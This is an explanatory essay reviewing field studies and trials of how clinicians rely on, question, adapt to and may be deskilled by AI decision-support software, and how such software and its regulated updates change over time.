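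Each morning, the clinics received a spreadsheet that ranked patients by risk on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as dangerous. Over three months, the program flagged patients on more than 500 patient-days when the nurses' checklist score was below three. Carboni observed no handover decision in which staff used the scores. When the ranking conflicted with their own view, staff assumed it was wrong and sometimes guessed why. One nurse suspected that the program picked up the word "aggressive" in sentences that said "not aggressive". He pointed out that the patient at the top of that day's list had merely asked to be kept apart from the group.

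Carboni and colleagues interpret this as nurses "reinstating doubt" in scores that leave no room for it. That reading is generous, because staff who always resolve a disagreement in their own favor may be dismissing the program rather than doubting it. They may have been right to dismiss it, but nobody can tell. The researchers did not check whether the flags were correct, and a low checklist score does not prove that a patient was harmless, especially on a ward where nurses adjust scores and leave incidents unreported. The poor records that weakened the program's training would also make the program hard to test.

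Radiologists elsewhere have ignored software for a similar reason. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied three groups of radiologists in a large US hospital who used AI to look for breast cancer, look for lung cancer or estimate the age of children's bones. In all three groups, the AI's results often differed from a radiologist's first judgment without explanation, which made the radiologists less certain. Only the lung cancer group consistently took the results into account. They had developed ways of questioning an unexpected result by relating the AI's finding to their own reasons for thinking otherwise. The other two groups did not do this and decided much as they would have without the software.

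### Making a decision understandable to colleagues

A clinician who accepts or rejects a program's output usually has to justify that decision to someone else. In *Holding AI to Account*, Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield (2022) bring together three of their group's field studies of breast cancer care in the UK, drawn from some 20 years of research. They call people accountable when their colleagues can see what they are doing and recognize it as reasonable in that organization, a broader meaning than being answerable after something has gone wrong.

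One of the studies was about how radiologists read mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. Two radiologists assessed each set and decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. They compared two views of the breast, used a magnifying glass and measured features with their fingers. They also left short notes on a shared form. On one form, the first reader wrote "new" next to a marked spot, and the second wrote a comment linking the finding to hormone replacement therapy. These notes would mean little to an outsider, but another radiologist can tell from them what the first reader saw and why it might matter.

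The same thing happens aloud in the meetings where teams plan treatment. The doctor responsible for a patient summarizes the patient's history, a radiologist presents the images, and a pathologist reports on the tissue samples. Then the doctor proposes what to do. Nurses and administrative staff correct details from their own records, and a surprising result can lead to a debate in which anyone with relevant knowledge may have to explain it. By the time the team reaches a decision, several people have heard the reasons for it and written them down.

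The third study followed a trial of software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms without explaining them, so radiologists supplied their own explanations. One dismissed a whole row of marks because they were "all on innocent things". Another had seen the software mark flaws near the edge of the film before, and concluded that it had done so again. Over time, the radiologists built up what Procter and colleagues call a "biography" of the system, a set of expectations based on how it had behaved. This helped them decide which marks to ignore. But because they did not know how the software worked, their explanations were likely to be partial and sometimes wrong.

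The developers intended the software to replace the first of the two readers. Procter and colleagues argue that it could not, because a first reader marks what a second reader would find relevant, whereas the software marked everything its analysis classed as suspicious and left the radiologist to sort the marks. It was never shown to improve screening in practice, and no screening service adopted it. Its many false marks were a problem, as was its lack of explanations. Newer programs are more accurate, and some give written reasons, so the study is better evidence of how radiologists deal with unexplained advice than of how well current software performs.

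Elish and Watkins (2020) describe a similar burden in *Repairing Innovation*, their study of Sepsis Watch, a program at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that needs urgent treatment. The program estimated the risk for patients in the emergency department, and nurses from another team monitored the results on a tablet and telephoned the doctor responsible. Besides passing on the results, the nurses had to decide when to call a busy doctor and how to word a warning based on a score they could not fully explain. They also had to manage the awkwardness of a nurse telling a doctor about the doctor's own patient.

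Elish and Watkins call this repair work because introducing the program disrupted how hospital staff normally worked together, and nurses had to repair the disruption. Whether a warning influenced treatment could depend on how well a nurse handled a phone call. Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone" for operators who take the blame for systems they barely control, was well placed to notice that the hospital overlooked the nurses' work.

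### What changed in two Danish hospitals

Galsgaard and Buch, in *Sorting Out Agencies in AI-supported Radiological Work Practices*, studied two hospitals that had gone further and let a program take over part of a radiologist's job. In 2022 and 2023, they shadowed staff 20 times for two to three hours each and interviewed all 14 participants, most more than once. They identify participants by Greek letters.

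At one hospital, software graded osteoarthritis in knee X-rays. Within 25 seconds it marked the image with arrows and gave a diagnosis. The radiographer who had taken the X-ray then told the patient the result. If the software found no osteoarthritis, the patient had a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan within two hours. Radiographers are experts in producing images and do not normally make diagnoses. Managers had given them the impression that the software read images as well as a senior radiologist.

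On the first day, radiographer Alfa was about to tell a patient that the software had found osteoarthritis when Beta, an experienced colleague who helped to manage the project, looked at the images and disagreed. A senior radiologist confirmed that there was no osteoarthritis, and Beta sent the patient for an MRI scan against the protocol. The software company said the error was probably technical. The project team considered having someone check every result, but that would have defeated the aim of saving staff time. They decided to keep the error quiet and continue as planned, with radiologists reviewing the images two to three weeks later.

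Beta later regretted stopping the procedure and thought it would have been better to wait and see how the program did next time. Alfa drew the opposite lesson and, although the protocol did not require it, began taking an extra look at the X-rays to make sure that "nothing obviously is wrong" and consulting someone senior in cases of strong disagreement. Other radiographers also checked more, and each examination took longer.

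The other hospital used AI in breast cancer screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram without knowing the other's opinion. For images with a low risk score, the program replaced the first radiologist. A radiologist called Theta noticed that this had ended the blind reading, because the screen showed who the first reader was. If a colleague had read the images first, Theta knew that the program had scored the case as medium or high risk. When the program was the first reader, Theta knew that the risk was supposedly low and zoomed in on the program's markings to look for mistakes "instead of reading the images objectively". Theta had also become more likely to recall women with a middling score, even when nothing in the images seemed to justify it.

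Reactions varied within this one department. Tau, who had over 30 years of experience, often ignored the program because it slowed the work down. Sigma felt reassured to see it listed as first reader and considered it safer than junior radiologists. Eta began rechecking the program's flags carefully and spending much more time on each image after a near miss. Two colleagues had overlooked tissue that the program had flagged in a woman's breast. They happened to notice something else in the same breast and sent her for an examination, at which Eta found a large cancerous nodule in the flagged area.

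The study had only 14 participants, and the hospitals were still in an early stage of using the software. Galsgaard also works for a regional test center for AI in radiology that helped fund the research. This job probably made it easier to observe the project team's meetings, but it might have made some staff less frank about their doubts. Even so, the stories they told reflected poorly on the software and its managers.

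### When clinicians questioned the software

The table compares the cases that have enough detail to examine why some of these clinicians questioned the program's output while others accepted it.

| Setting | Contact with the patient | Able to do the task unaided | Learned how cases turned out | Response to the software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dutch dermatology | Could call the patient in | Yes | Sometimes | Investigated alarms |
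| Estonian laboratory | Rare | No | No sign of it | Took results as fact |
| Dutch psychiatric wards | Throughout the shift | Yes | Often within hours | Rejected scores they disagreed with |
| UK mammogram trial | None while reading | Yes | Not described | Explained away or acted on each mark |
| Danish knee X-rays | Yes | Only in part | After two to three weeks, if at all | Began to check after an error |
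| Danish breast screening | Usually none | Yes | Occasionally | Ranged from ignoring it to rechecking every flag |

Prior skill fits the pattern best. The UK radiologists could dismiss a row of marks because they could see for themselves that the marked spots were harmless. In Estonia, nobody had ever done the task without the program. Alfa was in between, able to notice an obvious mistake but probably not a subtle one. If clinicians need skill to question a program, it matters whether they keep that skill after years of using one.

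Skill alone was not enough, though. Theta, an experienced reader, still recalled women because of a score. The controlled heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues showed the same weakness. People who had reached the right answer unaided gave it up when they received wrong advice.

Van Voorst thinks clinicians need to meet patients to develop intuition and a mechanical sixth sense. The mammogram trial counts against this as a general rule, because radiologists there questioned the software without seeing any patients. Evidence from outside the program seems to help, whether it comes from seeing the patient, another image or a colleague's note.

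Elsewhere in her thesis, Carboni describes two nurses in an intensive care unit who were sitting beneath a corridor monitor when its alarm indicated that a patient's heart had stopped. They went on talking, because the same screen showed that the patient still had blood pressure, so the sensor had to be faulty. Later, the alarm sounded again while both were in other patients' rooms, where they could see only those patients' readings. This time they hurried out to check. They were just as skilled as before, but they could no longer see the blood pressure reading that had let them dismiss the first alarm.

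Feedback on outcomes strongly affected people in both Danish hospitals, but in different ways. Alfa began to check the program after it made an error, while Eta began to check human readings against the program after her colleagues made one. Both reactions are understandable, but a single memorable case is poor evidence of how often a program or a radiologist is wrong. The dermatologists had better evidence, since they knew from pilot studies what kind of mistake the program tended to make.

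The questioning also took extra time in both Danish hospitals, where managers had bought the software to save time. On the psychiatric wards, nurses who distrusted the checklist still used it when the ward was busy and short of staff. A radiographer with a full waiting room probably won't keep taking that extra look.

Clinicians also need the standing to object. Beta could stop the knee procedure because Beta was senior and helped run the project. Alfa had learned to follow the program's result and was unsure whether checking it was allowed. The nurses at Duke had to persuade a doctor before a warning could affect a patient's care.

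These cases don't prove what causes clinicians to question software, because they differ in disease, program, country and year as well as in the conditions compared here. A hospital could test some of these conditions, for instance by giving the same program to radiologists who later learn the diagnosis and to others who don't. The test would also have to measure accuracy, because questioning is useful only if it changes more wrong answers than right ones. For example, the dermatologist who frowned at a high score may have spared a patient an operation or delayed treatment of a cancer.

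### Do these scenes show a single decision-maker?

Van Voorst concludes from her fieldwork that a "hybrid decision-making unit" of human and machine makes the decisions. Her reasons are that each would probably have decided differently alone, that it is very difficult to tell who contributed what, and that both adjust to each other. She also reports that doctors treated the software as a colleague. One called it "my thinking buddy", and others told the screen that they didn't believe it.

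The way the doctors talked to the program shows that they found it natural to treat it as a colleague. It is only weak evidence that the program shared in the decision as a colleague would, because people also talk to simple machines as if they were people.

The claim that the dermatologist and the program would each have decided differently alone is more interesting, because it resembles the strict test for a joint decision. But van Voorst did not record what those decisions would have been, so it is hard to say who contributed what. This gap in the records does not show that their contributions had merged. Even her own description separates them, with the program producing a high number and the dermatologist deciding that something looked off and asking to see the patient.

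The strongest reason to treat the doctor and the program as a unit would be that each adjusts to the other. Van Voorst writes that clinicians' feedback on the program "will contribute to its optimization for future use", but she does not report what feedback the dermatologists gave, whether it reached the developers or whether a later version gave different scores. She also did not measure errors before and after, so her observations do not support the claim that doctor and machine function "increasingly effectively" as a unit.

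She also cites the psychiatric pilot as a case of staff feeding their expertise back into AI, but Carboni's account does not support this. The program drew on the nurses' notes, but the scores the nurses altered were on the paper-style checklist. The data scientist tuned the program without the nurses, and as far as Carboni reports, their objections to its scores did not change it during the pilot.

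Van Voorst sees little tinkering in the Estonian laboratory, yet she considers its staff and their program a hybrid unit too, at least to some extent. If the term covers both a doctor who investigates alarms and a laboratory that accepts whatever the program produces, it cannot explain why only the doctor checks. She wants agency to stay "somewhat distributed and balanced" between people and software, but finding out whether it is balanced would require looking at each separately.

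Galsgaard and Buch accept that people and software affect each other in practice, but argue that their contributions remain distinct. A radiologist judges, cares about the patient and answers for the result, while a program computes an output from its training and settings. Their example of a near miss in breast screening supports this view. The program flagged the tissue, two radiologists missed the cancer, and an examination done for another reason found it. If the department knew only that the hybrid unit of radiologists and software had nearly failed, it would not know whether to change the software, the way radiologists use its flags or the training of its staff.

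Van Voorst's criticism of human oversight is stronger. Regulators count on the overseer to judge independently of the software, and Theta's experience suggests that this may not happen. The name on the screen affected where Theta looked and how carefully, before Theta had formed an opinion to compare with the program's. This is a serious objection to relying on a human overseer, even if Theta alone makes the decision.

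## How clinicians change with repeated use

Some of the Danish radiologists, including Theta, changed how they read mammograms while the software was still new. Researchers who visit a department in the early months can record such changes, but they can't tell which will become habits unless they keep measuring, and few researchers have done so.

### Adjusting to each other

Many scholars who treat clinician and software as a unit also say that each changes the other. Co-adaptation means that, with repeated use, clinicians adjust to the software, and the software, its settings or its data adjust to the clinicians. The term applies only when both sides change.

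The idea has a precedent in studies of laboratory science. In *The Mangle of Practice* (1995), the sociologist Andrew Pickering described research as a dialectic of resistance and accommodation. Resistance occurs when a scientist builds a machine and it fails to do what she wanted. She accommodates by altering the machine, her purpose or the way her team works, and tries again. One of Pickering's cases is the bubble chamber, in which charged particles leave trails of bubbles. Its inventor, Donald Glaser, wanted to use it to study cosmic rays but could not get it to respond in time to a passing ray. He ended up changing both the instrument and his aim, and used the chamber at particle accelerators, where physicists control when the particles arrive.

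Unlike Glaser, who could rebuild his own chamber, a radiologist who is tired of a triage program's false alarms usually can't change its threshold. She has to adapt to the program unless she can persuade someone else to alter it.

Stephen Barley studied this kind of accommodation in *Technology as an Occasion for Structuring* (1986), observing radiology departments at two Massachusetts hospitals as they began using identical CT scanners. In both, the scanners upset the usual relations between radiologists and the technologists who operate the equipment. But the departments ended up working differently, and technologists at one gained considerably more independence. The difference depended partly on who already understood CT when the scanner arrived. Barley's comparison is a good reason not to generalize from one hospital about how a program changes clinicians. People and their roles changed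 in his study while the scanners stayed much the same, so it is not a case of co-adaptation.

Van Voorst draws on two more recent ideas from research on algorithms outside medicine. Ignacio Siles and colleagues call the relation between users and recommendation algorithms "mutual domestication". Users fit the recommendations into their daily lives, while the platform works to turn users into "ideal consumers". Laura Savolainen and Minna Ruckenstein describe person and machine as co-evolving, each correcting itself in response to the other, "as if acting in unison".

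These descriptions of co-adaptation suit a streaming service better than a hospital. What someone watches tonight can change what the service recommends tomorrow. A radiologist can adapt to a fixed classifier within days, but overruling the classifier does not change it. It changes only when somebody decides to retrain, update or reset it.

### Learning, habit and instructions

Suppose radiologists open flagged head scans within three minutes in January but take ten minutes in June. They may have learned which flags tend to be false. If the program has not changed, this learning is one-sided, and the delay should be longest for the kinds of scan the program usually gets wrong. The UK radiologists who built up a "biography" of their mammogram software learned this way, and so did van Voorst's dermatologists, as far as anyone has documented.

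Clinicians may instead have stopped noticing the flag because it appears so often. This weakening response to a repeated stimulus, called habituation, doesn't require them to know how often the flag is right. The delay should then be about the same for true and false flags, and changing the flag's color might shorten it.

The delay may instead have grown because the head of department told everyone in April to finish the current scan before opening a flagged one. This policy change would cause a sudden increase on one date, and radiologists with no opinion of the program would slow down as much as the rest. A hospital that looks only at the average delay in January and June cannot tell these explanations apart. To call the change co-adaptation, the hospital would also need evidence that somebody had altered the program, its settings or its data in response to the radiologists' behavior.

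### Relying too much and too little

Clinicians can get worse at using a program in two opposite ways. Over-reliance is the share of the program's wrong outputs that the clinician follows, and under-reliance is the share of its right outputs that she overrides:

over-reliance = wrong outputs followed / all wrong outputs

under-reliance = right outputs overridden / all right outputs

One can fall while the other rises. For example, a program might answer yes or no on 1,000 scans a month and be right on 900. A radiologist might become more skeptical of it between her first and sixth months, perhaps after a run of false alarms.

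| | First month | Sixth month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong outputs she follows, of 100 | 60 | 30 |
| Right outputs she overrides, of 900 | 45 | 135 |
| Over-reliance | 60% | 30% |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 15% |
| Wrong final answers | 105 | 165 |

Her over-reliance has halved, but her errors have risen from 105 to 165 because she now overrides more of the program's right answers. The program is right nine times out of ten, so she has far more opportunities to override a right answer than to follow a wrong one. If it were right on fewer than 750 of the 1,000 scans, her later habits would produce fewer errors than her earlier ones. This count gives equal weight to a missed bleed and a needless second look, although they aren't equally bad.

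If a clinician's rate of accepting the program's output fell from 91.5% to 79.5%, a hospital that tracked only that rate could not tell whether she had become more discerning or just more stubborn.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a program's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. It is narrower than over-reliance, since a clinician may also follow a wrong output because she would have made the same mistake without it. In *Automation complacency*, Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) distinguish this bias from complacency, in which people stop watching a system because they assume it is running smoothly. They cite a 2023 crossover study in which AI made clinicians more accurate overall, but nearly half of the errors they made while using it were associated with the AI misleading them. Clinicians at every level of expertise were vulnerable, and in interviews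 they denied that the program had misled them.

Knowing that AI can give wrong advice may not stop clinicians from being misled by it. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) describes a trial in which wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. Explanations don't reliably help either. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) write in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* that showing users more information about a model's output often has inconsistent effects across studies.

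Researchers seem to worry less about under-reliance, but it can waste a good program. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. The physicians with access either didn't ask for answers it could have provided or didn't accept the ones they got.

### From one session to several years

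Most of this evidence comes from short experiments with prepared cases. These can establish that advice misleads people, because the researcher controls when the advice is wrong, but they are a poor guide to what happens after a year. Participants in the study by Schlicker and colleagues had 40 heart sounds in which to notice that a program was failing, while a hospital doctor may have months and colleagues to ask. Automation bias might weaken as clinicians learn what a program gets wrong, or strengthen as they lose the habit of checking. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI does not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

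To show a lasting change, a researcher would have to measure the same clinicians repeatedly and compare them with similar clinicians who lack the software. She would also have to test the software's users without it to find out what they have learned or lost.

*A systematic review of clinicians’ acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) sorted 67 papers from hospitals by how long the software had been running. Clinicians rarely questioned the accuracy of the software's input data until it had been in use for seven to twelve months, when they also reported understanding the software better. Studies from the second to the fifth year often described clinicians who combined the software's recommendations with their own judgment and rejected those that did not fit. In one hospital, staff who used a chemotherapy prescribing system became more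 "watchful" of what it did automatically.

Newton and colleagues take this as support for the theory that clinicians judge a program's limitations more accurately as they become familiar with it. That goes further than the studies allow, because clinicians who reject whatever conflicts with their own view will also follow fewer wrong recommendations. They will override more of the right ones too, so researchers can't distinguish better judgment from stubbornness without checking which recommendations were right.

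The comparison over time is also weak. Only six of the studies covered the second to the fifth year, and the review compares different clinicians using different programs, so a difference between the first year and the fourth may simply reflect the difference between, say, a sepsis alert and an insulin calculator. Programs that staff disliked may also have disappeared before anyone could study them at five years. Newton and colleagues acknowledge much of this. None of the included studies was designed to follow change over time, and the reviewers had to exclude 196 other papers that did not report how long after launch the data were collected. Only 13 of the 67 studies examined AI-based systems, and most of the software followed fixed rules or guidelines.

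The review also found no study of how new staff adopt software that is already in place. A doctor who joins a ward five years after the software's launch may never have learned to do the task there without it, and she may pick up her colleagues' habits of using it before she has seen enough of its output to judge it herself.

### Alert fatigue and workarounds

The most common software in the review was the interruptive medication alert, which stops a doctor in the middle of an order. Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to warnings after receiving too many, especially irrelevant ones. Part of it is habituation and part is reasonable learning. If nine in ten warnings have been irrelevant, a doctor who expects the next one to be irrelevant will usually be right, but she may also dismiss a relevant one without reading it.

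A program that detects more patients at risk can help fewer of them. Suppose one program flags 95% of patients who are about to deteriorate, but raises so many false alarms that staff act on only half of its warnings. Then 47.5% of those patients would get help. If a stricter program flagged 80% of them and staff acted on 90% of its warnings, 72% would get help.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that, before the launch of a program for clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, its most serious warnings kept appearing because parts of the patient's history were missing from the record. The requests for this information were not unreasonable, but satisfying all of them would have required clinicians to change how they wrote notes too drastically, so the developers made the threshold more lenient. They also found that acknowledging one warning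 could repeatedly trigger another check and another warning while the clinician was still typing.

When clinicians can't change software that hinders their work, they may find a workaround, a way of doing the job that the designers didn't intend. Newton and colleagues found that researchers rarely reported workarounds until the software had been in place for more than five years. They point out that a workaround can make up for a bad design but also lead to errors. The Dutch psychiatric nurses who altered a patient's violence score rather than isolate him were using a workaround, and it left a misleading record.

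Clinicians can make software ineffective through habit, without meaning to avoid it. In Nairobi, some clinicians were used to writing up visits afterwards. By the time they entered a prescription and the program flagged a problem, the patient might already have gone to collect the medicine.

### Fewer red alerts in Nairobi

The Nairobi program belongs to Penda Health, a network of clinics where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship. Whenever a clinician filled in an important field, such as the diagnosis, the program sent the notes to GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI. The model returned green for no concern, yellow for advice the clinician could choose to open, or red. A red response opened a window that the clinician had to acknowledge, but she could still keep her decision.

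In early 2025, Penda gave the program to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. It ran invisibly for the other half, so Korom and colleagues could count the alerts those clinicians would have received. The comparison covered 39,849 visits over 11 weeks. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its authors worked for OpenAI or Penda.

At first, the alerts made little difference. In both groups, 35% to 40% of visits ended with at least one red response unresolved. Penda's managers reviewed the alerts, thought them generally sound and started a campaign in which respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others. Each clinician also learned what share of their own visits ended with a red response unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. The overall share fell to 20% in the group with the program and stayed at 40% in the other.

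Much of that fall is probably a response to management. People who know their employer is tracking a number usually try to improve it, and a clinician could improve this one without agreeing with the advice. The fall also varied among clinicians. The tenth with the best records went from leaving about 20% of visits in red to none, while those with the worst records lost some of their improvement toward the end.

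A second measure is better evidence that clinicians learned to avoid some of the things that triggered alerts. Korom and colleagues also counted visits in which the first response in any category was red, before the clinician had received any advice in that category. The share of these visits fell from 45% to 35% over the study with the program, but stayed between 45% and 50% without it. The fall also appeared in history-taking alone, an early step in the visit, so it wasn't just a result of early warnings improving later decisions.

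The clinicians may have become better at medicine, or they may have learned to write notes that avoid alerts. The two overlap, because a missing blood pressure reading triggers an alert and a clinician who starts measuring blood pressure is giving better care. But a fuller note doesn't always mean a more careful examination. Independent physicians who did not know about the program rated a sample of visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group that had it, but they too had only the notes to judge from. The study never removed the program for a month to see whether the number of alerts it would have raised rose again, which would have helped show what the clinicians had learned.

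Penda's staff also changed the program during the first month, adjusting its instructions and thresholds after clinicians complained about problems such as requests for tests that the clinics didn't offer. This makes Penda one of the better documented cases of co-adaptation, although the program did not adapt by itself.

A randomized trial of nearly the same program began in the same network four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues describe it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, who had no extra incentives to follow the program's advice. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the program and 2.0% in the group without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower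 with the program, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Any benefit to patients over two weeks is therefore likely to be modest.

The trial also provides a rare expert judgment of whether the advice was right. A panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. Even if they ignored all 82 neutral or inappropriate alerts, they also ignored at least 150 of the 918 sound ones, an under-reliance rate of at least 16%. If following advice only partly counts as overriding it, the minimum rises to about 79%. The panel judged that 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified.

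Penda's earlier campaign tried to reduce this kind of under-reliance. But a clinician who never ends a visit with a red alert showing will also have followed any bad ones she received, and about one in 24 red alerts in the trial was bad. A manager who rewards clinicians for clearing alerts also needs to know how many of those alerts were bad. Agweyu and colleagues don't report a trend in adherence, so it is unclear from the trial whether clinicians got better at telling good alerts from bad ones. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one would probably make different mistakes.

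### Finding polyps without the program

Clinicians in Nairobi seem to have carried something over from one visit to the next. Others worry about the opposite effect, deskilling, in which clinicians who have done a task with software for a while can no longer do it unaided. Deskilling matters for safety because programs break down and hospitals change suppliers. It also affects what a doctor can fairly be blamed for missing.

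The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. The doctor guides a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyzes the same video and marks suspected growths on the screen. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, using the software raised the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Most of the gain came from small adenomas.

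Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors perform without AI after they have started using it. Four Polish centers introduced the software in late 2021 but continued to perform some colonoscopies unaided. The adenoma detection rate in unaided colonoscopies fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). A center that used the software in half of its colonoscopies would have to find adenomas in an extra 6% of those patients to make up for the loss in the others.

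Reiss, in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, reported a drop of roughly 20% in doctors' ability to detect adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues concluded more cautiously that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection, suggesting a negative effect on doctors' behavior. The difference between ability and behavior matters because a doctor who has grown used to waiting for a mark on the screen may look less actively when none can appear, and may recover after a week or two without the software, while one who has lost the skill would need retraining.

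Sánchez classes before-and-after comparisons like this one as signals that can suggest a hypothesis but not confirm it. No group of doctors went without the software over the same months, so something else that changed that winter could explain the fall. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but not for every characteristic that might matter. In the figures that HMP Global Learning Network reproduces, the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or older as in younger patients, and 0.69 times as high after AI exposure as before it. Since one patient characteristic can have such a large effect, a modest shift in another that they didn't adjust for could account for part of the decline.

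In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of five millimeters or more. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

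| Doctors | Before | With the software | After removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while the software was on. After it was removed, their odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start, once adjusted for differences between patients. The unadjusted results suggest they kept some of the gain, but by then they were seeing older patients and fewer with inflammatory bowel disease, a group in which they found fewer polyps. As a group, the six experienced doctors barely changed at any stage, though three did worse after removal than before and three did better.

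Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using the software in other examinations when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so deskilling may wear off once doctors stop using the software. A third study makes this less convincing. According to Pedersen and colleagues, Okumura and colleagues followed unaided colonoscopies for three years after their center adopted such software and found no decline. Doctors who were already good at detecting adenomas improved faster. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this "a reassuring signal", but doctors may improve over three years for many reasons, and that improvement could hide any deskilling.

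The Norwegian result doesn't refute the Polish one. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the software was removed were 0.93 times those before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. A loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 looks unlikely for them, but a smaller one is possible. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under five millimeters, so if the Polish doctors mainly stopped noticing tiny adenomas, the same change would not have shown up in this trial. Such a loss would matter less to patients, because tiny polyps rarely become cancers. And since the software had no measurable effect on the experienced Norwegians while it was on, they may have paid it too little attention to become dependent on it.

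One study found deskilling in colonoscopy and two did not, so it remains plausible but unproven. The doctors in all three could already find polyps without the software. Even the inexperienced Norwegians had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. Doctors who train with the software from their first day may never acquire this skill, and a before-and-after comparison would not reveal that they lack it.

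## How the software and its data change in response

The colonoscopy studies measured changes in doctors, which are only half of co-adaptation. Clinicians' experience may also change the software or its data, depending on how the program can change.

### Four ways a program's output can change

The quickest change is to the risk score that triggers an alarm, which a hospital can often set itself. If nurses complain about false alarms, the hospital may raise this threshold from 30% to 40%. The model's estimates stay the same, but a patient with an estimated risk of 35% no longer triggers an alarm. Penda Health's staff in Nairobi similarly adjusted thresholds after clinicians complained. Clinicians probably have the most influence over this kind of change, because the people who hear their complaints can act on them.

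A vendor update replaces the program with a new version, perhaps one trained on more scans or adapted to another make of scanner. The vendor may have made the change for other customers, so a radiologist whose own complaints had no effect may still find that the program flags scans differently.

Developers can also retrain a model on recent patient records. If clinicians were already using the model, those records describe patients whose treatment it influenced. Clinicians then affect the next version by treating patients and recording what happened to them, even if they give no feedback.

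A language-model assistant's answers can change because the vendor replaces the underlying model or because the same model receives different text, such as earlier messages, the patient's chart or saved notes about a particular doctor's preferences. Unlike a fixed classifier, an assistant that uses such context can adapt to one doctor within a single conversation.

### Planned changes to approved devices

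Few FDA-authorized devices seem to use programs that adjust themselves during use. When the agency finalized its guidance on planned changes in December 2024, Healthcare Dive described the AI devices on the market as "locked", meaning their algorithms could not adapt over time. A manufacturer could still replace one locked version with another.

Some manufacturers can do this without a new filing because they have a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends a plan in three parts. The manufacturer first lists the specific changes it intends to make, such as retraining on new data from the same kind of patient or accepting images from another company's scanner. It then explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks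 of each change and of all the changes together. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025, and *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same basic arrangement.

The plan must keep the device within its intended use, so a manufacturer could not use it to turn a program that flags bleeding into one that diagnoses tumors. The manufacturer must also state in advance what test results a new version has to achieve and commit to not releasing a version that falls short. Departing from the plan can make the product illegal to sell.

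Updates under a plan may be the same for every customer or differ between hospitals. The FDA is also willing to consider automatic updates, which it calls "continuous learning", and suggests that manufacturers limit how much these updates can change the program. So US rules leave room for a program that adapts to one hospital's patients and equipment.

Few manufacturers have taken up the option. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The number is growing, at least in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review of data up to April 2026, found 34 radiology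 AI devices with plans, 22 of them cleared in 2025. Most of the planned changes involved retraining, compatibility with more equipment or improvements to the algorithm. None of the public summaries specified how far performance must fall before the manufacturer retrains the model.

The 5.4% figure does not measure the share of devices that change. Manufacturers without a plan can file for permission to make a significant change and can make smaller ones without filing, while manufacturers with a plan may never have used it. The counts also leave out unregulated software, such as a hospital's own risk scores and general-purpose language models. Most authorized devices probably run a fixed version that the vendor replaces from time to time. Clinicians' experience may influence the replacement, but only if the vendor collects it and decides to use it.

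### When a better version makes the pair worse

Manufacturers don't always tell users about updates in a way they are likely to notice. Eglovitch reports that among devices with a plan for notifying users, 70% relied on changes to the label or instructions, 33% on a notice in the software and 30% on direct correspondence, with some using more than one method. A radiologist who has used a program for two years probably doesn't reread its instructions and may miss an update announced only there.

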